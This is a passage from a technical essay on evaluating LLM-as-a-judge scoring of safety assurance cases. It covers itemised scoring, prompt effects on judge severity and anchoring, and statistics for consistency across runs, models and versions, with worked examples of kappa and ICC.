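On 341 individual items, each of three model judges matched the majority verdict of three attorneys about 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure like Fleiss' kappa but for two raters, was between 0.708 and 0.726. Pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.644. This comparison slightly favors the models, because a majority verdict is more stable than one attorney's opinion. Preparing the list of items for each question took about four hours of attorneys' time.

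Other results are weaker. In *LexRubric* (2026), another legal benchmark, a judge agreed with experts on 79.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.589. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges were far too strict, agreeing only 22% to 49% of the time when experts considered a requirement met. Judges like these would reject nearly every case if a case had to pass every item.

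Even small error rates compound under such a rule. GPT-5.4, the judge Drozdov's team chose, rejected about one in ten of the items the attorneys accepted. If those errors were independent, a flawless answer with nine items would pass only about 37% of the time, and a flawless assurance case with 50 items would pass less than 1% of the time. The actual effect was milder, and GPT-5.4's overall verdict matched the attorneys' for 86.7% of answers, probably because its errors clustered or fell on answers that failed anyway. People would still need a way to check each "no" in a long assurance case.

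Yarotskyi, D'Abruzzo Pereira and Campos (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications*, compared itemised and overall scores directly. They asked five models whether 42 pieces of web application code followed 16 security practices, such as rejecting input that fails a check. They then combined the answers into a trust score between 0 and 1 (best) with a weighted harmonic mean:

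T = 1 / (w₁/r₁ + w₂/r₂ + … + wₙ/rₙ)

Here r is 1 if the code follows a practice and 0 if it doesn't. The weights w add up to 1 and are larger for practices linked to more publicly known vulnerabilities. The whole score approaches 0 if any r does, whereas in an ordinary average 15 good answers could hide one bad one. As written, the formula can only give 0 or 1, but the published scores include values such as 0.01, so the team presumably used a small positive number for a missing practice.

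They also gave the models the itemised answers and asked for an overall score without the formula. These scores were wrong by 0.40 to 0.60 on average, which is very poor, since always answering 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. But the reference scores came from applying the same formula to human experts' answers. The models had to match the output of a formula they hadn't been given, so the test favoured itemising. More convincing evidence for itemising is that in most set-ups the itemised scores separated secure code from versions with known vulnerabilities.

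Scoring a case item by item works less well when flaws interact. Suppose a pump case claims that the controller keeps the flow at the programmed rate, and that an alarm sounds if the flow is too high. Both claims have test evidence, so both get a "yes". But if the controller and the alarm rely on the same flow sensor, a sensor that reads too low would defeat both protections. A rule that requires every item can also be too strict. It would fail a case for a missing alarm test, even though the test may matter little if a mechanical valve limits the flow anyway.

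Adding questions about combinations of elements helps only up to a point, because the 27 elements of the pump excerpt form 351 pairs and some flaws involve three or more elements. A list of yes/no items may be enough for well-formedness. For argument criticism and defeat, it makes more sense to score the whole argument as well, so that a case that passes every item but scores 2 out of 5 goes to an expert.

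## Writing the prompt: zero-shot, step-by-step reasoning and worked examples

When Yu's team added chain-of-thought steps to their prompts, three of the four models gave worse scores to the same cases. But the two types of prompt differ in much more than reasoning, so the experiment can't show that reasoning makes a model stricter or helps it detect more faults.

### What the chain-of-thought prompts added

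The zero-shot prompt already calls for some reasoning, since any score other than 1 (the best) has to come with reasons or suggestions. The chain-of-thought prompt that Yu and colleagues used keeps this text and adds four things:

- **A second definition of the criterion.** In the zero-shot prompt, argument comprehension means identifying the key points of the argument. The added text is about whether the evidence satisfies the requirements and relates to the main goal, which is a harder test.
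- **An order to look for faults.** The steps are about finding and repairing problems. For argument criticism and defeat, the model also has to list defeaters.
- **A notation.** Each fault goes on a line of its own, in a fixed format with the label of the element and a description of the problem. There is no notation for strengths.
- **A way to skip the steps.** The model may skip them only if it finds no issues, and it then has to explain why the case is perfect.

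The score and the reasons may also come in a different order. The zero-shot prompt doesn't specify which comes first, but the wording about skipping the steps suggests that the score follows the steps. The answer's notation could matter too, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite earlier work in which strict output formats tended to make models worse at open-ended reasoning but not at classification.

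The prompt also has no obvious option for a good case with small faults. The model either reports issues or declares the case perfect, and after listing eight issues it may be unlikely to give a 2, even if all eight are trivial.

### Why three models became harsher and one didn't

With the chain-of-thought prompts, the average score got worse by 0.29 points for GPT-4o, 0.30 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.64 for GPT-4.1, but improved by 0.17 for DeepSeek-R1. Nobody has tested why, so the explanations here are hypotheses.

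Searching for faults may itself have made the three models harsher. A long safety argument nearly always contains something to criticise, and a model instructed to list faults will usually list some. The scores for the separate criteria support this explanation only weakly. For argument criticism and defeat, the zero-shot prompt already includes instructions to find criticisms and list defeaters, so the steps add less. The three models' scores on that criterion got worse by 0.24 points on average, compared with 0.40 to 0.53 on the others. But the zero-shot prompt for well-formedness also mentions finding errors, and those scores got worse by 0.47.

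Alternatively, the steps may have helped the models notice real faults in the pump and messaging cases, which would justify the worse scores. If so, those two cases should account for most of the change, and scores for the other two should have hardly changed. Anyone with the individual scores could check this.

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, whatever the prompt. Even with the zero-shot prompt, it may already have been looking for faults, which would explain why it was so severe from the start. The steps might then have narrowed its search to the points on the list. A change of 0.17 on four cases could also be due to chance. And because DeepSeek-R1 was the only reasoning model in the experiment, we can't separate the effect of its reasoning from the effects of its other peculiarities.

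### Asking for faults in correct work

Research on code offers better evidence that asking a judge to find faults can make it harsher. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program. They asked five models whether each program met its requirement. One prompt called for only a yes or no, another also called for an explanation, and the longest called for an explanation and a repair if the answer was no.

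This is how often the models rejected correct programs in one of the three test sets, HumanEval:

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

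GPT-4o stopped accepting buggy programs, but it had accepted only four before. Its wrong rejections rose from 43 to 120, so its total mistakes more than doubled.

The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so GPT-4o's written explanation can't have led to its verdict. Asking for an explanation seems in itself to have made the model stricter. Of the models' wrong rejections that came with an explanation, 48% cited a logic error that wasn't there and another 14% cited an invented requirement. An example of the latter would be marking down a pump's assurance case for lacking an alarm that no safety requirement calls for.

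The effect varies a lot between models, though. Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct programs when the prompt required an explanation. In Jin and Chen's experiment, GPT-4o changed far more than Gemini, but in Yu's the two changed by almost the same amount, so the results for code don't fully carry over.

An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), describes a prompt that reduces these wrong rejections. The model first lists what the code has to do, then checks the code against each item and gives a verdict. For an assurance case, the model could list what the argument must show for the top claim to hold, then check whether the argument shows it. The model still reasons, but the prompt doesn't imply that the case has faults.

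Newer models also become stricter when the prompt is longer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions, with the correct answers in the prompt. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of the models' mistakes with a minimal prompt, and 52.4% with a long prompt that contained principles, steps and examples. Accuracy hardly changed, so the long prompt mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another. It changed several things at once, so the steps may not be responsible for this shift.

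### Whether reasoning improves the score

The cleanest tests keep the prompt the same and switch a model's reasoning on or off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does this with three small Qwen 3 models picking the better of two answers. Reasoning raised the largest model's (4 billion parameters) average accuracy over four categories from 79.1% to 89.7%. Adding seven worked examples instead raised it by only 4.5 points and needed far more computation.

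On safety questions, where the judge had to recognise things like a proper refusal of a harmful request, a detailed rubric without reasoning worked better than reasoning. The same model scored 95.3% with the rubric and 87.7% with reasoning. For the rule-based parts of an assurance case review, a written list of what to check may likewise help more than reasoning.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison with Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most with maths and code, but it helped little with safety and knowledge questions and sometimes made the results worse. In individual examples, the team found that reasoning could hurt by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Yu's models may have made a similar mistake when they criticised references to documents they hadn't received.

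The evidence against reasoning comes from taking an average of the scores the model might give, instead of the single score it writes. A language model assigns a probability to every next word, and so to each score on the scale. If it gives 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the average is 7.4, although the model would most likely write 7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used these averages with GPT-4o and three smaller models on a scale from 1 to 9 (best). The models did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

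Reasoning made only a small difference for GPT-4o. When it scored answers one at a time, it picked the better answer 88.0% of the time without reasoning and 87.4% with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 79.3% and 72.7%. When the team used only the most likely score, as most people do, GPT-4o did slightly better with reasoning (85.1%) than without it (84.0%).

Reasoning also narrowed the spread of probabilities. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to a fall from 0.41 to 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Wang's team measured this spread after the model had written one particular piece of reasoning, so a narrow spread doesn't mean the model would give the same score on another run. Once a model has written that the overinfusion goal is empty, it may give nearly all the probability to a 2 out of 5. In another run, it could miss the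 gap and give nearly all the probability to a 4.

Reasoning also seems to matter less when the rest of the prompt is good. Yamauchi and colleagues found that it helped GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B less once the prompt included detailed criteria. In the exam-marking test, switching the ten reasoning models between low and medium reasoning effort changed their accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on average. More reasoning might help more with assurance cases, though, because they don't come with an answer key as the exam did. None of these studies had a judge score a whole safety argument.

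### Reasons first or score first

A language model writes its answer in order, so a score at the start can't depend on reasons written after it. If a judge opens by giving the pump case 4 out of 5, its review may describe the empty overinfusion goal as a small gap because that fits the score. If the review comes first, the judge can take the gap into account when it chooses the score.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for ranking several texts. The judge first writes short notes on each text and criterion, with passages from the source as evidence. The program then locks the notes, and the judge scores the texts using only the notes. For an assurance case, the notes could give the label of each relevant element so that a person could check them quickly. The drawback is that if the judge misses a gap in the case when writing its notes, it cannot find it later.

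The order probably matters less for a model that reasons before it answers, because it may already have settled on a score by then. This is also a guess, but it's easy to test by swapping the order on a few cases.

### How one worked example can anchor the score

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested for it by having eight models score 20 short texts from 0 to 5 (best). In some prompts they added a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was random but always below the pass mark of 4.

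With the note, the average score fell by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1, 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B. The share of texts that GPT-4.1 passed also fell by 14 percentage points. In a follow-up on a single model and task, neither chain-of-thought steps nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the effect. The presence of the note seemed to matter more than the value of the low score, so the number may not be the only cause.

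A worked example is different because its score belongs to another case. It's also meant to influence the judge, by showing how strict to be. But one example shows only one point on the scale, and a judge that has seen only one case, scored 2, might treat 2 as the normal score.

Yu's results don't clearly show that the worked example pulled the models' scores towards one number. If it had, the four models' average scores should have been closer together with the example than without it, but they were further apart. Gemini's scores changed most, becoming 0.43 points milder on average. The published prompt has only a placeholder for the example's review, so it's unclear which score, if any, the example included.

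Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, compared good and bad examples. They had GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, score four answers to each of 1,753 questions from 1 to 10 (best). It gave the correct answer the highest score 71.7% of the time without an example, 72.4% with a good example and 73.8% with a bad one. A single sentence about what to focus on helped slightly more (74.7%). The benefit of an example disappeared when the team averaged eight scores for each answer.

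This provides little evidence about anchoring, though, because the test measured only which answer scored highest. If a bad example raised all four scores by a point, the same answer would usually still score highest, but an assurance case judged against a pass mark could pass when it should fail.

### Changing one thing at a time

Some of Yu's co-authors had separated two parts of a prompt before. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, in *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, had a model suggest defeaters with and without a worked example, and with and without background information about the system, in all four combinations. A similar approach for scores could use six prompts:

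| Prompt | What the model does before it gives the score |
|---|---|
| Bare request | Nothing. It gives only the score. |
| Neutral reasoning | It goes through the argument and writes down what supports each claim. |
| Fault-finding | It goes through the argument and lists every fault. |
| Fault-finding plus strengths | It lists every fault and every well-supported claim. |
| Example with a good score | It reads a reviewed case with a score of 4, then follows the neutral prompt. |
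| Example with a bad score | It reads the same case and review with a score of 2, then follows the neutral prompt. |

The criterion's definition, the scale (here 5 is the best score) and the answer format should stay the same throughout, with the score always last.

Each case should come in two versions, one sound and one with a planted fault, such as a pump case from which someone has removed the support for the overinfusion goal. Otherwise a harsher judge and a better judge can look the same. Here are two invented results for the fault-finding prompt:

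| Result | Sound version | Faulty version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reasoning | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fault-finding, if judgment improves | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Fault-finding, if the judge only becomes harsher | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Fault-finding lowers the average score in both results, but it helps to tell the versions apart in only one. Yu's experiment does not include this comparison.

Comparing the bare request with neutral reasoning would show what reasoning adds by itself. If the gap stays the same, the reasoning hasn't improved the scores, though the written review may still be useful.

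Changing the fault-finding prompt to ask for strengths as well would show whether a more balanced search undoes the harshness. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), however, people and models rated how plausible answers were, and seeing arguments on both sides moved the ratings of good and bad answers towards the middle. Arguments in favour alone raised the ratings, and arguments against alone lowered them. If the same happened with assurance cases, the average score might look fair while the gap between sound and faulty versions shrank.

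The two example prompts differ only in the score attached to the example, so any consistent difference between the scores the model returns is anchoring. The example should be a borderline case that could defensibly score 2 or 4, with a written review that fits either score. Another prompt with the same example but no score would show whether reading another case by itself affects the model's scores.

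Running each of the six prompts five times on every case in the ten pairs, with one criterion, takes 600 runs per model. The analysis should compare the prompts on each case and treat the ten pairs as the sample, because we learn nothing about other cases from extra runs on the pump case. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise based their margins of error on their 20 tasks, although they had more than 185,000 valid scores.

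A model that reasons by default does so even when given the bare request. If the model has a setting that turns reasoning off, as GPT-5.4 does, it's worth running the bare request with reasoning on and off. Without such a setting, comparing the bare request with neutral reasoning measures only the effect of asking for more reasoning.

Until someone runs this comparison, it's probably safest to use a neutral prompt for the score and a separate fault-finding prompt for the written review. The developer still gets a detailed list of possible faults, and the instruction to find them can't affect the score. If the review contains a serious fault that the score doesn't seem to reflect, a person should look at the case.

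## Measuring consistency across runs, models and versions

The score of an unchanged assurance case can change with the run, the judge model or the model version. Measuring these effects separately is useful because they need different remedies. For example, averaging over more runs reduces the effect of variation between runs, but it does not correct a judge model that is too severe.

### Repeated runs of one judge

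Suppose a judge scores the pump case five times on a scale where 5 is best, and gives 2, 3, 3, 4 and 3. The average is 3.0. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average, is 0.71. Dividing it by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error of the average:

0.71 / √5 = 0.32

For five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average (2.78 comes from Student's t-distribution). That makes 3.0 ± 0.88, or about 2.1 to 3.9. After five runs, then, we still can't tell whether the judge's long-run average for this case is closer to 2 or to 4. If the standard deviation stays at 0.71, more runs narrow the interval like this:

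| Runs | 95% margin on either side of the average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.20 |

The gains from adding runs shrink quickly. In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026), a model scored one image 5,000 times, and researchers then examined random subsets of the scores. The spread fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of runs and had nearly levelled off after about 50 runs.

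More runs don't remove bias. If experts would give the pump case a 4 and the judge consistently scores a point too low, its average will settle at 3. After 5,000 runs, the interval around that average would be tiny but still wouldn't include the experts' 4.

### Temperature zero doesn't remove the variation

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Setting it to zero usually makes the scores steadier, but they can still change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, with the temperature at zero and the model version fixed, then repeated the whole test unchanged. The total score moved by about one point out of 100, but the results for individual prompts (a win for either model or a tie) changed 21.2% of the time.

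The total hardly moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Similar changes in assurance case scores might not show up in a company's average over a hundred cases, but they would matter to a developer whose case went from a pass to a fail.

When two answers had tied in one run, the result changed in 43.4% of reruns, compared with about 5% when one answer had clearly won. Assurance case scores probably deserve the most distrust when they fall between two descriptions on the scale, especially if the pass mark is there too.

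Reasoning seems to add variation. When Yorke repeated prompts that had GPT-4.1 reason before its verdict, 17.7% to 21.2% of them gave a different result, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% of prompts that allowed only a verdict. But without reasoning, the model also declared far more ties (43.5% instead of 18.5% in one comparison), so it may have been steadier partly because it chose a winner less often. Some of the verdict-only prompts also left out other instructions.

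A temperature of zero can also hide uncertainty, because a model that assigns a 3 only slightly more probability than a 4 will answer 3 nearly every time. At a higher temperature, the mixture of 3s and 4s would show that the case is borderline.

Consistency also has to be measured over runs that actually took place. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models rate explanations of which kinds of business pose a payment risk, and reported the standard deviation of each rating over ten runs. Their outline of the prompt appears to tell the model to carry out the ten runs itself and report the average and spread. If they used it that way, the model may have made up a plausible spread. In one of their examples, the scores for the five criteria average 9.22 out of 10, but the final score is 9.02. It's safer to send the prompt ten times in separate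 conversations and calculate the spread with ordinary software.

### Why five runs on four cases aren't twenty cases

Yu's 20 scores for each model and criterion contain much less information than scores for 20 different cases would, because five scores for the pump case mostly repeat one another.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of scores by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

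Here m is the number of runs per case, and the ICC is the share of variation that comes from real differences between cases. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports ICCs of 0.59 to 0.95 for language models on programming tasks. If the ICCs for assurance cases are similar, the design effect for five runs is between 3.4 and 4.8, so the 20 scores are equivalent to only about four to six independent scores. With an ICC of 0.59, even a thousand runs on each of the four cases would be equivalent to fewer than seven independent scores.

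### Comparing judges with Fleiss' kappa and the ICC

Fleiss' kappa starts from the pairs of judges who gave a case the same score. The formula is:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs that match, averaged over the cases. Pₑ is the share that would match by chance. To calculate it, we square each score's share of all the ratings and add up the squares. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares models with people using Cohen's kappa for two raters, which has the same form but bases chance agreement on each rater's own mix of scores.

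Here is an invented example with five cases and four judges, where 5 is the best score:

| Case | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Four judges form six pairs, and in every case exactly one pair matches, so P is 1/6, or 0.167. The 20 ratings consist of three 1s, six 2s, seven 3s, three 4s and one 5. Chance agreement is therefore:

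Pₑ = (3/20)² + (6/20)² + (7/20)² + (3/20)² + (1/20)² = 0.26

Kappa is (0.167 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = −0.13. On that number alone, the judges agree less often than chance would predict.

But the table shows that the four judges broadly agree on which cases are better, though they differ in severity. All four rank case 4 first or tied for first, and case 5 last or tied for last. Judge C always gives one point more than judge A, and judge D always gives two points more than A. Judge B's scores put the cases in almost the same order.

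The ICC can show this because it comes in two versions. Both divide the variation between cases by a total, but only one of them includes severity in that total:

ICC for consistency = V(cases) / (V(cases) + V(rest))

ICC for absolute agreement = V(cases) / (V(cases) + V(judges) + V(rest))

V(cases) is the variance due to real differences between the cases, V(judges) is the variance due to differences in severity, and V(rest) is whatever remains. To estimate them, we first calculate three "mean squares":

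- For cases, multiply the variance of the five case averages by the number of judges: 0.644 × 4 = 2.575.
- For judges, multiply the variance of the four judges' averages by the number of cases: 0.757 × 5 = 3.783.
- For the rest, predict every rating from its case average plus its judge's average minus the overall average. The squared errors add up to 0.9, and dividing by (5 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 12 gives 0.075.

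The variances follow from these:

V(cases) = (2.575 − 0.075) / 4 = 0.625

V(judges) = (3.783 − 0.075) / 5 = 0.742

V(rest) = 0.075

The ICC for consistency is 0.625 / 0.700 = 0.89, and the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.625 / 1.442 = 0.43. The gap is large because the judges differ in severity. If we subtract one point from all of judge C's scores and two from all of judge D's, even kappa rises from −0.13 to 0.69.

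The same kappa can also come from judges who really do disagree. In the next table, each judge gives exactly the same set of scores as before, but to different cases:

| Case | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The judges' averages haven't changed, and kappa is still −0.13. But judges A and D now give case 1 the highest score of the five, while judge B gives it the lowest and judge C ties it for lowest. The ICC for consistency falls from 0.89 to −0.30. Estimates below zero can occur in small samples, and they mean the scores show no sign of a shared view of quality.

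A kappa near zero therefore doesn't by itself show that judges disagree about quality. We can tell only from the raw ratings whether the kappas Yu's team published come from a situation like the first table, the second, or a mixture.

Correlations have the opposite weakness, because they don't measure how severe a judge is. A judge that is always too strict by the same amount can correlate very well with experts and still fail cases that they would pass. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, includes the average size of the errors.

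### When the cases are too few or too similar

Agreement statistics also depend on which cases we choose. If we keep only cases 1, 2 and 3 from the first table, the ICC for consistency drops from 0.89 to 0.75. If we keep only cases 2 and 3, which differ in a single score, it drops to 0. The ratings are unchanged, but the judges now have almost no difference in quality to agree about.

The same happens with repeated runs of one judge. The reliability of an average over k runs is:

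reliability = V(cases) / (V(cases) + V(runs) / k)

In the example at the start of this section, the standard deviation between runs was 0.71, so V(runs) is 0.5. With five runs, the reliability is 1.0 / 1.1 = 0.91 if the cases vary widely, with a variance of 1.0, but only 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33 if they are nearly alike, with a variance of 0.05.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) measured how often language models mention brands. With five runs, reliability was 0.96 for a varied set of models and questions, but only 0.27 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52) for five prompts whose results hardly differed. Five prompts were too few to determine how many runs would be enough.

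Kappa has another problem when most cases get the same score. Suppose two judges rate 20 cases. They both give 18 of them a 4, and each judge gives a 3 to a different one of the other two and a 4 to the remaining one. They match on 90% of the cases. But because 95% of all the ratings are 4s, chance agreement is 90.5%, and kappa is −0.05.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out Cohen's kappa for this reason, citing work from 1990 that described the paradox. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both kappa and the plain percentage of matches, which seems the better choice. The percentage is easy to understand, and a big difference between the two is a reason to check how often the judges used each score.

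Both problems could have affected Yu's experiment. The four cases may not differ much in quality, and if most of the scores were 3s, kappa would be low even for judges who often gave the same score.

### How much judges differ in severity

The most thorough measurement of severity comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored its essays at least three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

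ENEM essays get a score from 0 to 1,000 (best). On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points higher than the human graders and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points lower. The gap of 219 points between the models corresponds to almost 0.9 points on a five-point scale, close to the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 with Yu's zero-shot prompts. The models' correlations with the human scores were similar (0.50 for Llama and 0.53 for Claude), so correlations alone would not have revealed this gap.

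Trained markers differ from each other much less than the models do. On the English essays, the average scores of two trained markers were about 1% of the scale apart, while the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33% of the scale. Eleven models are more likely to include an extreme one than two markers, but after allowing for this, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as between the markers.

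Sunkavalli also split the variation in the ENEM scores into its sources:

| Source | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Real differences between essays, including their topics | 60.2% |
| Differences in severity between judges | 16.7% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Differences between runs | 7.8% |

Putting these shares into the two formulas gives an ICC of about 0.72 for consistency and 0.60 for absolute agreement. Extra runs can reduce only the last 7.8%, while the choice of judge affects about four times as much. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly reports that the choice of judge was most often the main source of variation, and that temperature and extra runs mattered much less. With a budget for 20 runs, using four judges for five runs each will usually reveal more than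 using one judge for all 20.

Severity also depends on the material and the prompt. In Sunkavalli's study, rewording the Portuguese instructions hardly changed the ranking of the judges by severity, but rewording the English instructions changed it a lot. The judges were more severe on better essays in two of the four English sets, and less severe on them in another. A severity figure from essay marking therefore can't simply be applied to safety cases, and correcting for severity may take more than adding the same number to every score.

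Judges also disagree about quality in other studies. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 200 texts on each of several measures. Scores for a text varied two to four times as much between judges as they did across ten runs of a single judge.

The judges disagreed partly because some scored more harshly than others. When they rated how faithful answers were to their sources, from 0 to 1 (best), Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini 0.823. Harshness doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the judges also ranked the texts differently. Their rank correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.68, about as low as their agreement on the scores themselves (0.42 to 0.68).

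Dalerci and colleagues then read the texts on which the judges differed most. GPT-4o Mini rated an answer unfaithful unless the source stated the link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted links that a reader could infer. Two judges could differ over the pump case in the same way if a test report implied but didn't state that the flow sensor was accurate enough. A clearer criterion might fix such a disagreement, but subtracting a point from one judge's scores wouldn't.

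### When the provider changes the model

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays. A plus sign means that the newer model was more lenient:

| Change of model | Shift in the average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
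| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to be chance. They went in different directions, and Claude Sonnet became more lenient and then more severe. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its students' scores fall by 133 points, even if the essays were equally good. On a five-point scale, that shift would be about half a point. All the models ran on one company's servers, so changes to the software there may have contributed to the shifts.

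Scoring a fixed set of cases reveals such shifts. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that if the cases and their human scores never change, only a change in the judge can change the results. In Sunkavalli's version, both models score the same essays three times, and a paired t-test checks whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays, but few users would need to detect it because it equals less than 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

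This check requires only the old model's scores for the same cases, so it's practical for assurance cases, where expert scores are scarce. Telling whether the new version is better or worse than the old one does require expert scores. It's wise to save the old scores because a provider can cut off access to a model, as happened to Sunkavalli with Claude Sonnet 4 in the middle of the study.

Upgrading a model can change more than its average score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three pairs of older and newer models on proposals for machine learning research. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and it was better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. Mistral Small 3.2 was also more lenient than version 3.1, but the larger problem is that it gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

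Mistral's written comments did not reveal this, so someone who read a few of its reviews of assurance cases could easily conclude that the upgrade had gone well. The comments were specific to each proposal, and when the model only had to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed when it had to turn its judgment into a number. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of the scores, and the same model still told good work from bad on code reviews.

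Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version with about 200 runs on a fixed set before relying on it. The first check is whether the scores still vary, and if they are all the same, the new version shouldn't be used for that task. If the scores do vary, the next check is the order of the cases. If the order has changed by more than it does between two runs of the same version, all the cases need new scores, since no formula can convert the old ones. If only the average has changed, adjusting the scores may be enough.

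The fixed set should resemble the cases the judge will score in real use. Gemma 4 looked clearly stricter than Gemma 3, by 0.30 standard deviations, on a set made up partly of proposals chosen for being clean or flawed. On the ordinary proposals, the difference was 0.11, which could have been chance.

### A judge can be consistent and wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) compared the two properties in two small models run on local computers, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model scored 300 short answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100 (best), and nine people scored the same answers.

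| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average bias (plus means too generous) | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Llama was more consistent than the other model but less accurate. The two models' scores correlated better with each other (0.531) than either model's did with the human scores, so comparing the models with each other wouldn't have revealed the inaccuracy.

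Both judges are small and old by current standards, and a tiny version of GPT-2 wrote the answers, so better models would probably do better. Any two of the nine people's scores correlated at 0.967 on average, which is surprisingly high for independent ratings of open-ended answers. The main point doesn't depend on the exact figures, since a model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct answer.

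Sunkavalli's stronger models also gave consistent scores that were not always accurate. Nine of the 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. But when Sunkavalli used the scores of one of the two trained markers as the reference, even the best model was less accurate than the other marker on three of the four English sets.

Making judges agree doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer scoring instructions raised agreement among language-model judges but not their agreement with people. Similarly, a panel of simulated experts that returns the same verdict every time could still be wrong.

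### A short procedure

This procedure measures consistency only, so the first five steps can come before anyone collects expert ratings.

1. Choose about 20 cases of clearly different quality, including some with planted faults. If only four or five cases are available, it's better to publish every score than to rely on a kappa or an ICC.
2. Fix the exact model version, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the prompt, the scale and the format of the case. Use the settings planned for real use, and start a new conversation for every run so that the model can't see its earlier scores.
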